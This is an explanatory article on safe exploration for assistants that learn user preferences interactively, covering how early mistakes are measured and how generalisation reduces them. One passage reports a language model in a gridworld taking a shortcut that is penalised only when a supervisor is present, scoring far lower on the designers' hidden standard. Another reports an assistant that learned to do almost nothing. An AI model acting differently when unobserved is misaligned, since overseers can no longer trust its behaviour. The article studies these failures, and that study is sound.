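# Safe exploration in interactive learning: the cost of early mistakes before a learned reward generalises correctly

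## Learning what a user wants by acting for them

Safe exploration in interactive learning is the problem of limiting the harm a system does while it is still learning what its user wants. Such a system acts on the user's behalf, for example by answering email, ordering groceries, writing code or moving things around a kitchen. Nobody gives it a full account of the user's preferences, partly because few people could write one. It learns by acting and adjusting to the user's reactions. Some of its early actions will be bad by the user's own standard, and a real person suffers the consequences.

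Evans, in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, lists three ways to tell a machine what counts as good behaviour: a programmer writes a reward function in advance (a rule that scores how good each action is), the system infers one by watching a person do the task, or a person supplies rewards while the system acts. This section concerns the third. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, split it into learning from the user what to achieve and learning by trial and error how to achieve it. They assumed that people can often judge a result more easily than they can produce it. The learned reward is the system's estimate of the user's standard, fitted to the user's feedback.

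### The interaction loop

Take a household assistant that describes everything it might do by ten yes/no attributes. Does the action cost money? Will other people see it? Can it be undone? Does it concern family? Does it concern the user's work, reveal something private, speak in the user's name, use something that belongs to someone else, take effect at night, or set up something that repeats? Ten such questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, and so 1,024 kinds of action. In the simplest version the learned reward is a list of ten weights, one per attribute. With yes counted as +1 and no as −1, the predicted score of an action is

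w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀,

where each x is the answer to one question and each w is the assistant's estimate of how much the user cares about it, and in which direction.

Suppose the user's sister has a birthday tomorrow and there is no present in the house. The assistant first lists what it could do: order a gift, send a message in the user's name, remind the user, or do nothing. It scores each option with its current weights. Then it either takes one of them or asks the user a question, which takes up the user's time. Evans accounts for this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the objective for each reward the system asks to see. Say the assistant orders the gift, and the user replies that it was far too expensive. The assistant adjusts its weights to fit this reply as well as the earlier ones. Changing the weight on "costs money" also changes its prediction for every other action that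 costs money. The next interaction starts from the new weights.

Feedback can come from a user's actions as well as from scores or complaints. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft. The assistant has to infer which house the person wants, out of more than 10^400 possibilities, solely from what the person does. In one episode the assistant built the walls too tall, the person broke a single block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other surplus blocks itself. One correction was enough to repair this early mistake, which did little damage because misplaced blocks in Minecraft can be removed. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant cut the number of blocks the human had to place or break from about 200 to 158.

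More recent systems, such as the agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), ask for clarification before they act and take corrections afterwards.

### Why the assistant has to try things it is unsure about

An assistant gets feedback mostly on the things it does, so a cautious designer who restricts it to actions it already expects the user to like also restricts what it can learn. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal on current information but help the learner find out more. A learner that never explores, and always takes the option it currently estimates to be best, is called greedy.

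*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how a greedy learner, which always picks the action with the highest estimated success rate, can miss a better one. The learner has tried one action a thousand times with 600 successes, a second a thousand times with 400 successes, and a third five times with two successes. It will choose the first action and will probably keep choosing it, because more trials barely change its estimate. Ignoring the second action is sensible, but the third could easily be better than the first, and the greedy learner will almost never check.

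Shared attributes help less with this than one might expect, even though an assistant that learns about money from one purchase has learned something about all purchases. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which a greedy learner gets stuck, for any finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The learner gets stuck because of what the paper calls a decoy, a false reward function that ranks a suboptimal action highest but correctly predicts that action's reward. An example with three attributes, modelled on the paper's proof, shows how this happens.

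| | Can be undone | Costs money | Others see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's true weight | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Decoy's weight | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The user would most like actions that are reversible, free and private, which score 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2. An assistant that has settled on the decoy weights prefers actions that are reversible, free and public, and predicts a score of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0 for them. The user's true score for those actions is also 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0. Because the feedback always matches the prediction, the assistant has no reason to revise its weights and never learns that the user prefers privacy.

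Slivkins and colleagues prove that when rewards are weighted sums like this one and every combination of attributes is available, almost every possible user has a decoy. If the assistant starts from a single noisy reading of each action, it has some chance, which may be very small, of settling on the decoy permanently. The trap is also fairly mild in this model, because the user only misses out on better service. Each candidate reward function gives its own favourite action a positive score, so if the user disliked that action, the result would contradict the prediction and the assistant would move on.

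The greedy learner does succeed, however, if the attributes of the available options vary widely enough between rounds, because its choices then test all of its weights without deliberate exploration. How much a real household assistant needs to explore deliberately therefore depends on how varied its days are. An assistant that faces the same menu every morning needs to explore more than one that deals with a leaking pipe on Monday and a school play on Tuesday.

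A learner can also learn to do nothing. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, most of its early attempts to place or break a block were wrong and lost it a point. This penalty was the clearest signal in the data, so the assistant gradually came to build almost nothing. Even the best-tuned version made few mistakes but helped little, contributing about 7% of the finished house, compared with 27% for the method they proposed.

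The standard remedy for greedy choice is Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. The learner draws a reward function at random from those that could explain the feedback so far, favouring the likelier ones. It takes the action that would be best if that function were true, observes the response and updates its probabilities. In the three-action example, it would pick the first action about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second practically never, so it experiments with actions that might turn out to be best.

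In this basic form, though, the rule ignores how badly an experiment might turn out, so it favours an action that could be disastrous if the action could also be excellent. Amodei and colleagues raise the same worry about exploration in general. Methods that pick actions at random, or that treat untried actions as promising, do nothing to avoid danger, and a method that consistently follows a mistaken plan could do more damage than one that acts at random.

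### An unknown environment and an unknown standard

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a fictional office cleaning robot as a running example. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper classes this as an accident in which the designer has specified the correct objective, and the robot would behave well if its beliefs were accurate. But the robot does not yet know how the world works, and may learn that outlets are dangerous only by putting a wet mop into one. Many of the paper's remedies follow from this diagnosis, such as practising in a simulator, staying within a region where any error is recoverable, and letting a trusted controller take over before a crash. Another is to use existing knowledge to choose a safer way to learn.

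*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this classic problem into a small test. A robot on an island, drawn as a grid of squares, has to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which would break it. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. It is also told at each moment exactly how far it is from the nearest water. The points measure exactly what the designers care about, so the difficulty lies in staying out of the water from the very first step of learning.

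The household assistant faces a different difficulty. It may know that if it forwards a medical letter to the user's brother, the brother will read it, but not know whether the user would be grateful or furious. Leike, Krueger and colleagues remark that there are emails a personal assistant should never write, and many of them could be sent without any technical problem. If the assistant doesn't know what the user wants, it cannot tell which of its possible actions would be mistakes. A list of forbidden actions covers only those that somebody has been able to specify, and a simulator can show the assistant the consequences of the email but not what this particular user thinks of them.

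*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising undesirable behaviour or harm from an algorithm's learning process, which covers both cases. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) separate them in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, where a robot first explores its surroundings safely and then learns what people value. That order makes sense for a robot arm that must avoid hitting things, but an assistant can't follow it when its first action already affects somebody's money or family.

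Recent evidence suggests that the two problems are also separate in practice. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rewrote the gridworlds as text and gave them to four language models, the newest from 2025, with no training on the task and no explanation of the goals or hazards. On the island, all four came close to the maximum of about 45 points, with averages between 43.7 and 46.0. The models could often infer what the map symbols stood for, so general knowledge took the place of dangerous trials, as in the tiger book example.

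They did much worse on a task where the designers' real standard differs from the visible points. Taking a shortcut loses the agent 30 points when a supervisor is present and none when the supervisor is away, but the designers want the agent to avoid it either way. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, averaged 28.1 visible points but 13.4 on the designers' hidden score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to an interactive assistant, because a user can tell the assistant that it has done wrong, and nobody in the gridworld tells the model. The result does show that an agent can be competent in its environment and still fall short of a standard it does not know.

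The older problem remains for learners that start with less knowledge. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the island by trial and error, most of them learned to walk into the water. Each step lost a point and drowning ended the episode, so drowning scored better than wandering without ever finding the goal.

### The stolen candy

Gu and colleagues note that a robot learning purely by trial and error cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The main hope for an assistant that must learn its user's standard is that small mistakes are similar enough to large ones that it can learn to avoid the large ones without making them.

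Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot assistant that steals some candy. The user thinks this is slightly harmful and penalises it. The robot should learn not to steal candy and to avoid similar actions the user would consider harmful, including ones it has never tried. It should learn this quickly, because a user may be unwilling or unable to give hundreds or thousands of rounds of feedback. They use simulated learners, which choose actions by Thompson sampling, to test how well this works when learner and user differ about which actions are similar.

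The candy theft is one of the household assistant's 1,024 kinds of action, and the penalty applies to its whole combination of answers. The theft used something that belonged to someone else, but it was also free, private and easy to make good by buying another bag. If the assistant concludes that the user objected to using other people's property, it will leave the neighbour's car alone as well. If it concludes that the user objected to getting things for free, it will start paying for what it used to get for nothing, and will be as likely as before to use the car. The penalty is consistent with either conclusion, and whichever one the assistant draws will change its predictions for all 1,024 kinds of action.

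## What counts as an early mistake, and how its cost is measured

An early mistake is an action that is bad by the user's true standard and that the assistant takes before its learned reward scores that action correctly. The candy theft is one example, and forwarding a private medical letter would be another. To compare two assistants, researchers have to turn each one's list of mistakes into a number. They do this in at least six ways, and these can rank the same two assistants in opposite orders.

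Suppose two assistants each serve the same user for 300 interactions. One buys the wrong milk thirty times and does everything else well. The other always buys the right milk, but once forwards a medical letter to the user's brother. The user rates the harm of each wrong carton at 1 point and the harm of forwarding the letter at 200.

| | Milk assistant | Letter assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of mistakes | 30 | 1 |
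| Share of interactions that went wrong | 10% | 0.3% |
| Mistakes worse than 5 points | 0 | 1 |
| Summed harm | 30 | 200 |
| Worst single harm | 1 | 200 |

The letter assistant does better on the first two rows and worse on the other three. Its ranking on summed harm depends on the user's scale, and it would have done better there too if the user had rated the letter at 20 points. Adding up the harm requires knowing how this user weighs a letter against a carton of milk, which the assistants are still learning.

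### Counting mistakes

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives the strictest way to count mistakes. On each trial, the learner sees a list of yes/no attributes, predicts yes or no, and finds out whether it was right. A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions it makes, whatever cases it sees and whichever rule in a given class is the true one.

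Littlestone's simplest example is the halving algorithm. It keeps every rule that fits the feedback so far and predicts whatever most of them predict. When that prediction is wrong, it removes the rules that made it, which are at least half of those left. Starting from N rules, it can therefore make at most log₂N mistakes. If the assistant knows that the user objects to exactly one of the ten attributes, it has ten candidate rules and will make at most three mistakes.

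The guarantee holds only if the true rule is on the list, and it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Littlestone points out that an adversary could repeat one familiar case any number of times before presenting a new one. The assistant's third mistake might come after two years without any, when the user has stopped checking, and it might be the letter. The bound also counts a wrong yes and a wrong no equally, although wrongly sending an email usually does more harm than wrongly holding one back.

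Counting only mistakes above a threshold leaves out the trivial ones. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) divides learning into episodes, each one complete attempt at a task, and defines Δₖ as the gap between the best achievable expected reward in episode k and what the learner's behaviour would earn on average. N_ε is the number of episodes in which Δₖ exceeds a chosen tolerance ε, and a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee caps this number with high probability. Wynn and colleagues likewise count their simulated learners' actions that fall below a threshold of acceptability.

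However, shortfalls smaller than the tolerance don't count as mistakes. Dann and colleagues observe that a learner can fall short by more than ε/2 in every episode and still meet the guarantee. Many algorithms do keep falling short, because they stop learning once they are within ε of the best. With a tolerance of 5 points, the milk assistant could go on buying the wrong milk forever. Dann and colleagues therefore propose a guarantee that caps the number of mistakes at every tolerance at once. For small tolerances, their algorithm's cap grows roughly as 1/ε², so a tolerance ten times smaller allows about a hundred times as many mistakes.

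*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* uses a running average instead. The paper marks each task right or wrong, takes the share of wrong tasks in each pass through the training scenarios, and averages those shares over all passes so far:

average cumulative error after t passes = (PE₁ + PE₂ + … + PEₜ) / t.

An agent that gets 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of its tasks wrong in four successive passes has an average cumulative error of 25%, although its latest error rate is only 10%. Early mistakes stay in the average but affect it less as the agent continues working. The measure also gives every wrong task the same weight, so bringing the wrong drink counts as much as a mistake the user would remember for years.

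### Adding up the harm

Regret takes size into account. After T rounds it is the sum of all the gaps,

R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

Dann and colleagues object that the same sum can come from a few severe mistakes or many small ones. A doctor choosing drug treatments would want to know whether a total came from rare severe complications or frequent minor side effects. Regret also includes benefits the user missed. If each of the 300 errands is worth 1 point when done well, an assistant that does nothing harms nobody but has a regret of 300, which is more than either the milk assistant or the letter assistant.

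For this reason some researchers score harm separately from task performance. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose giving the agent a reward for doing its task and a cost for doing harm. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a threshold. With a single score, the designer has to choose how heavily to penalise harm, and cannot check the choice before training. If the penalty is too light, the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too heavy, the agent may learn nothing, much like the Minecraft assistant that stopped building. To measure safety during learning, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, the average cost over the whole of training.

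A method can have a low cost rate and still violate its constraints early in training. The method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) had a lower cost rate than its competitors, but it began with a burst of violations, which the paper describes as inevitable for this kind of method.

Adding up violations brings another problem, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls "error cancellations". Suppose the user allows the assistant to spend £50 a week, and it spends £80 one week and £20 the next. If it carries on like this, its overspending sums to zero after every second week, although it breaks the limit half the time. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up:

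weak violation = sum of (spending − limit)

strong violation = sum of max(0, spending − limit)

The assistant's strong violation grows by £30 every fortnight. Müller and colleagues point out that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the previous one. In their experiments, standard algorithms swung back and forth across the limit. With a modified version that damps these swings, the strong violation grew more slowly than the number of episodes.

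Later work has reduced the strong total further. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) aims for lost reward and violations that both grow in proportion to √T over T episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps violations almost constant, but its bound on lost reward grows as T^(5/6). Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the bound on lost reward is 100,000 instead of 1,000, so the added safety would come with a much longer period of poor service for users.

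Even the strong total can leave out a disaster, because these papers apply the limit to the expected cost of an episode. If a policy usually does little harm but occasionally causes a disaster, its expected cost can still be within the limit, and then no violation is recorded.

### A vanishing average and a growing total

Most regret theorems guarantee that regret is sublinear, meaning that the average loss per round, R(T)/T, tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The total loss can still grow without limit. Suppose an assistant forwards a private letter in round 10, again in round 100, again in round 1,000, and so on. After a million rounds it has done this six times and lost 1,200 points. The average loss is about a thousandth of a point per round and still falling, but the assistant will keep forwarding letters. Dann and colleagues prove that a learner can meet such a guarantee and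 still make infinitely many mistakes. In their medical example, the number of patients who receive the worst possible treatment could grow without end.

For harm that nobody can repair, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum with a product. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is

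μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An assistant with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a 37% chance of avoiding it for a thousand rounds. Steady improvement may not be enough either. If the risk is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, and so on, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for T rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1), which simplifies to 1/(T + 1). After 999 rounds, that chance is one in a thousand, even though the average risk per round has been about 0.65%.

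Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret: total regret, not just the average per round, must approach zero as T grows. The total can shrink even though past harm can't be undone, because the comparison is between separate runs of different planned lengths. A learner with a longer run ahead has to be more careful from the first round. If it keeps the risk in each round to 1/T², the total risk is about 1/T, or 1% for a hundred rounds and 0.1% for a thousand. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve this under certain conditions if it can ask a mentor for help. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is reckless.

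Ordinary regret can also reflect catastrophic mistakes if the loss from a single action is unbounded. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) models an agent that can do nothing and earn 0, or act and earn at most 1, with no limit on what it might lose. In one example, the loss grows with how unfamiliar the situation is, and situations vary so widely that their average unfamiliarity is infinite. A learner that always acts in the first round then has infinite expected regret, however well it behaves afterwards.

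### The reason for the mistake

Suppose an assistant buys a coffee that the user dislikes. The assistant may have bought it to find out whether the user likes dark roasts. It may have been confident the user would like it because it mistook a guest's order for the user's own. Or the user may have drunk this kind of coffee for years and stopped liking it that morning.

Each case wastes one cup, but the remedies differ. An experiment is worthwhile if what the assistant learns improves enough later purchases and asking the user would not have been an easier way to learn it. The misread order is harder to prevent, because an assistant that has no doubt has no reason to ask. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* calls such an agent "confidently wrong" and contrasts its mistakes with those that come from uncertainty the agent can recognise.

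The user would probably forgive the last purchase, since anyone with the same information would have made it. Whether it counts towards regret depends on the standard of comparison. Ordinary regret counts it in full, because it compares the assistant with one that already knows what the user wants. The regret that Plaut and colleagues use does not penalise an action the mentor would also have taken.

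The opposite case is a reckless method that happens to do no harm. Suppose an assistant handles private letters so carelessly that each has a 10% chance of going to the wrong person. After ten letters, about 35% of such assistants will have a perfect record. If we only count or add up actual harm, they will score as well as an assistant that checks every address.

Nothing bad has happened so far. But for a user deciding whether to hand over the next ten letters, the method matters more than the record, and the method is not safe. The product of the chances reflects this because it includes the risk the assistant took, even though no harm resulted. As Plaut and colleagues note, people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Somebody has to estimate the risk by examining the method, or by testing it where a misdirected letter would do no harm.

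### What the term covers

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced simulated environments for testing cautious learners and called for algorithms that are "safe even while learning". Soon afterwards, alignment researchers disagreed about what safe exploration meant. In machine learning, it usually meant that an agent makes no accidental mistakes as it explores, like a self-driving car that learns without a single collision.

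A critic of this definition asked who decides what counts as an accident. An engineer would count any unintended failure, which covers most of AI safety. If an accident is something the agent did not intend, preventing accidents only makes the agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has. If an accident is any behaviour that scores badly on the training objective, safe exploration becomes the general problem of making learned behaviour carry over to new situations.

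The critic preferred to define the field by the kind of exploration its researchers try to improve. An agent may explore within an episode because doing so helps it in that episode. Designers also make it explore across episodes so that training can discover better behaviour, and this may do harm in the current episode. The critic wanted researchers to reduce that harm and to study whether exploration helps correct an agent's aims. Suppose an agent trained in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit has learned to look for the arrow. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it will explore until it finds the arrow. It has no reason to try the exit as well, to find out which of the two its designers wanted.

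One opponent replied that the engineer's perspective suits existing systems well, since engineers can use their knowledge to steer training away from accidents. He or she considered an agent whose aims lead it to explore badly to be a separate problem that should have its own name, and argued that an agent unsure of its objective would have a reason to investigate the objective too. Another participant thought regret already covered the whole subject, because a learner cannot keep its regret low if it causes catastrophes that make up most of the total. Liaw and Plaut take this approach in their model, whereas Ray and colleagues reject any single score that mixes performance with safety.

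The critic did not insist on the name, and the concern about aims has continued since the argument over terminology ended. In March 2026, Riché, Gillioz and colleagues argued in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* that safety research has neglected how exploration during training shapes an agent's motivations. They reasoned that training can reward or discourage only the motivations that become active as the agent explores.

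## How generalising over attributes cuts the number of interactions

An assistant that memorises treats each of its 1,024 kinds of action as a separate case. It can't apply what it learns from a free errand to the same errand when it costs money. Even if the user's judgements are perfectly consistent, the assistant may need 1,024 of them, one for each kind of action.

Knowing a little about the user's standard can save most of that work. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second regular is there to stop him. Ten regulars can form 1,024 different groups, and an owner who memorises the outcome for each group may have to see them all. If the owner knows that there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker, but not who they are, there are only 10 × 9 = 90 possible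 explanations. Whenever the remaining explanations predict different outcomes for an evening's group, seeing what happens rules out at least one of them, so the owner needs at most 89 such evenings.

The weighted sum saves more. With a constant c for the score that doesn't depend on any attribute, the learned reward is

r(a) = c + w · x(a),

where w · x(a) is the sum of the ten weighted answers. This leaves eleven unknown numbers. Suppose the user first scores an action for which all ten answers are no, and then an action that differs only in costing money. Since yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the score changes by exactly 2w₁ and everything else cancels. Nine more comparisons of this kind give the other weights, and the first score then gives c. Eleven judgements have fixed the scores of all 1,024 kinds of action.

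Any eleven judgements are enough if they are independent, meaning the assistant could not have calculated any of them from the others. If everything it buys is also visible to other people, it cannot separate the weight on money from the weight on visibility.

The assistant can also predict some scores before it knows all the weights. In an example from Li and colleagues, a traveller learns that a road with attributes (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with attributes (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The traveller can then work out that a road with attributes (0, 1, 1) costs 2 without ever having used it. Li and colleagues show that a learner which assumes the best about uncertain routes takes a wrong one at most once per weight. For the household assistant, that would mean at most eleven mistakes, though one of them could still involve the medical letter. All of this assumes that the user's standard is a weighted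 sum of the listed attributes.

### Noisy judgements

Real users score the same action differently on different days. Suppose each score typically differs from the user's settled opinion by one point. To predict the score of an action with ten yeses from the eleven judgements above, the assistant must add up the last ten scores and subtract nine times the first. The prediction is then typically off by √(10 + 81), or about 9.5 points, which makes it useless.

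The assistant does better if it varies all ten attributes at once, with each one present in half of the judged actions, independently of the others. Every judgement then helps to estimate every weight. After n judgements, the typical error of a prediction is √(11/n) points, compared with √(1,024/n) for a memoriser that spreads its judgements evenly. Reducing that error to a quarter of a point takes 176 judgements with the weighted sum and 16,384 with memorising. Noise multiplies both counts by 16, but the weighted sum still needs about 93 times fewer judgements.

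Yes/no answers contain less information than scores. Li and colleagues use a standard bound under which estimating a probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of a larger error, takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) answers. The assistant needs 185 answers to estimate how often the user would approve of a single kind of action to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

Worst-case guarantees are even weaker. Li and colleagues report a bound for noisy weighted sums when somebody else chooses the order of the actions and the learner must be accurate whenever it commits to a prediction. This bound grows as d³/ε⁴, where d is the number of weights. With eleven weights and ε = 0.1, that is over 13 million judgements, before constants and logarithms, which is more than a memoriser would need. A learner may need far fewer in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

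### Learning from similar actions

The assistant can also generalise from a measure of how similar any two actions are, called a kernel. A Gaussian process combines a kernel with a starting estimate for every action and a degree of uncertainty about it. When the user judges action a for the first time, the estimate for any other action b changes by

k(a, b) / (k(a, a) + σ²) × (the user's score for a − the predicted score for a),

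where k(a, b) is the similarity and σ² is the variance of the noise in the user's scores.

For the assistant that stole the candy, suppose that every estimate starts at 0 with an uncertainty of 1, and that σ² is 0.25. The similarity of two actions is the number of attributes on which they agree minus the number on which they differ, divided by ten. The user scores the theft at −1.

| Action | Attributes shared with the theft | Similarity | New estimate | Remaining uncertainty |
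|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing candy again | 10 | 1.0 | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| Taking the neighbour's car | 8 | 0.6 | −0.48 | 0.84 |
| Reminding the user of a birthday | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Buying the user's boss a present | 3 | −0.4 | +0.32 | 0.93 |

A single judgement has changed the estimates for 772 of the 1,024 kinds of action. The other 252 share exactly five attributes with the theft.

This similarity measure is the weighted sum in another form. The assistant would get the same estimates by moving each of its ten weights by 0.08, away from the answer for the theft on that attribute. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight version for an agent that decides how to use its memory, when to look for more information and how to phrase its replies. The user gives one score for the whole result, and the update spreads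 that score over the choices that produced the result.

The present for the boss now looks attractive only because it is unlike stealing candy. A kernel that shrinks by the same proportion for each attribute on which two actions differ, such as e^(−h/4) for h differences, would avoid this. The estimate for the car would stay almost the same, at −0.49, but the estimate for the present would fall slightly, to −0.14. With this kernel the assistant could eventually fit any pattern of 1,024 scores, including patterns that no weighted sum can match. But if the user's opinions didn't follow the similarity measure at all, the assistant could need as many judgements as a memoriser.

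### Ignoring attributes that don't matter

An assistant with access to email and a calendar might record a thousand attributes of each action instead of ten, even though the user cares about only three. Solving for all the weights would take about a thousand judgements. Winnow, an algorithm in Littlestone's 1988 paper, makes far fewer mistakes if the user objects to an action exactly when it has at least one of k bad attributes.

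Winnow starts by giving each of the n attributes a weight of 1. It predicts an objection if the weights of the attributes present in an action add up to more than n/2. When it misses an objection, it doubles those weights. When it raises a false alarm, it sets them to zero.

A short argument limits both kinds of error. A false alarm never removes a bad attribute, because an action the user accepts doesn't have any. A missed objection doubles the weight of at least one bad attribute, and no weight can double more than log₂n times before it is large enough to trigger an objection by itself. Winnow therefore misses at most k log₂n objections. The weights add up to n at the start, each missed objection adds at most n/2, and each false alarm removes more than n/2, so there can be at most two more false alarms than missed objections. In total,

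mistakes ≤ 2k log₂n + 2.

Winnow makes at most 62 mistakes when three of 1,024 attributes are bad, and at most 122 when three of about a million are. The halving algorithm would make at most 27 mistakes in the smaller case, but it would have to track about 178 million possible rules, while Winnow stores 1,024 weights.

The bound assumes that the user never gives a wrong answer and that the rule has exactly this form. It also assumes that the assistant finds out about both kinds of error, which is harder to ensure at home. If the assistant predicts an objection and does nothing, the user may never notice, and so never say that the action would have been fine. Li and colleagues mention a variant called apple tasting, in which the learner gets feedback after only one of its two predictions. An assistant with such one-sided feedback could withhold harmless help indefinitely, because nothing would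 reset the weights behind its false alarms.

### Regret that depends on attributes

When actions have scores instead of yes/no labels, the corresponding theory is linear bandits. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. If it treats K actions separately, its worst-case regret over T rounds grows as √(KT), which is 32√T for 1,024 actions.

Jin and colleagues prove that their version of Thompson sampling has regret of at most about d^(3/2)√T, ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the number of weights. The number of actions doesn't appear in this bound. For the household assistant, the factor in front of √T is 11^(3/2), or about 36, which is no improvement. With twenty attributes, there are over a million kinds of action, and the factor is 1,024 when each action is treated separately but about 96 with 21 weights. Methods that choose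 whichever action has the highest plausible score have a better bound, proportional to d√T, which lowers the factor to 21.

These bounds need more than a correct list of attributes. In the theorem of Jin and colleagues, the weights never change, errors in the feedback average out to zero and are rarely large, and the true weights lie within a fixed distance of the starting guess. Every action also has an expected score between −1 and 1, so no action can score more than 2 points below the best one in expectation, and the theorem does not cover a letter that does 200 times as much harm as a carton of milk.

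The bound is also weakest early in learning. If we again ignore constants and logarithms, the limit for eleven weights stays above 2 points per round until about round 330, so until then it would hold even if the learner chose the worst action every time. The guarantee also requires more experimentation than ordinary Thompson sampling. With eleven weights and a 5% chance of failure, the learner must draw its first trial weights from a distribution about 17 times as wide as its actual uncertainty.

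In one experiment, sharing feedback between actions helped only slightly. The agent chose among 18 combinations of memory use, information gathering and reply style in customer-service tasks, for simulated users who preferred either concise or fuller explanations. After 20 learning tasks, it scored 0.717 for matching the preferred length, against 0.695 for an otherwise identical agent that learned about each combination separately. The two agents did not differ measurably in how many tasks they completed.

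There was little to gain from generalising over attributes here, because the model includes interactions between every pair of choices. Excluding task features, it has 14 free parameters for 18 combinations. Both agents also started with information about the user's preferences. Removing this information from the full system lowered its preference-matching score by 0.163, about seven times as much as removing generalisation did.

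### A few weights per user

A language model can write infinitely many replies, so it cannot memorise a user's opinion of each. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove that when users simply accept or reject replies, a learner can reliably learn to select acceptable ones from a finite amount of data if and only if the "alignment dimension" of its set of candidate reward functions is finite. This dimension is the largest number of pairs of replies such that, for every way of choosing one winner per pair, some candidate reward function accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers.

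If the reward is unrestricted, the 1,024 kinds of action have an alignment dimension of 512, because they form 512 separate pairs. If the user accepts any action whose weighted sum of ten attributes exceeds a threshold, the dimension is at most 10. With infinitely many possible replies and an unrestricted reward, the dimension is infinite and no fixed amount of feedback is enough. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates and that the model's probability of producing an acceptable reply is above some minimum.

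Recent personalisation methods restrict the reward by learning shared attributes from many users, and then only a few weights for each new one. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, train a neural network to score each reply on several base rewards, which turn out to correspond to qualities such as formality or conciseness. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these base rewards. To find the weights, the system shows the user pairs of replies and asks which is better. The model assumes that the user prefers the first reply with probability

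1 / (1 + e^(−difference in reward)),

so a lead of one point wins 73% of the time and a lead of three points 95%.

The system asks about the pair for which the remaining uncertainty about the weights matters most. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were more useful than 40 random ones, and the method needed about 25 times less data from a new user than a separate model for each user. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested it on 28 volunteers. After 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply to the ordinary reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Those 15 answers were enough only because the shared base rewards had already been learned from other users, who in this test were simulated, with 100 preferences each.

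In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) use no data from other users. They reduce the number of questions by treating each answer as free of noise, so that every comparison rules out all the weights that would have predicted the opposite answer. Some of the 960 people they recruited online chose among 20 food suggestions according to their own taste. The selected suggestion beat the model's default 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten, compared with 73% and 77% when the pairs were random. For images, the advantage over random pairs was smaller (82% against 79% after 20 comparisons).

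However, a single careless answer can exclude the user's true weights, and the method relaxes its assumption only when no weights fit all the answers. It also starts again with every request, so a user would have to answer ten more questions about tomorrow's dinner.

### How much the questions gain

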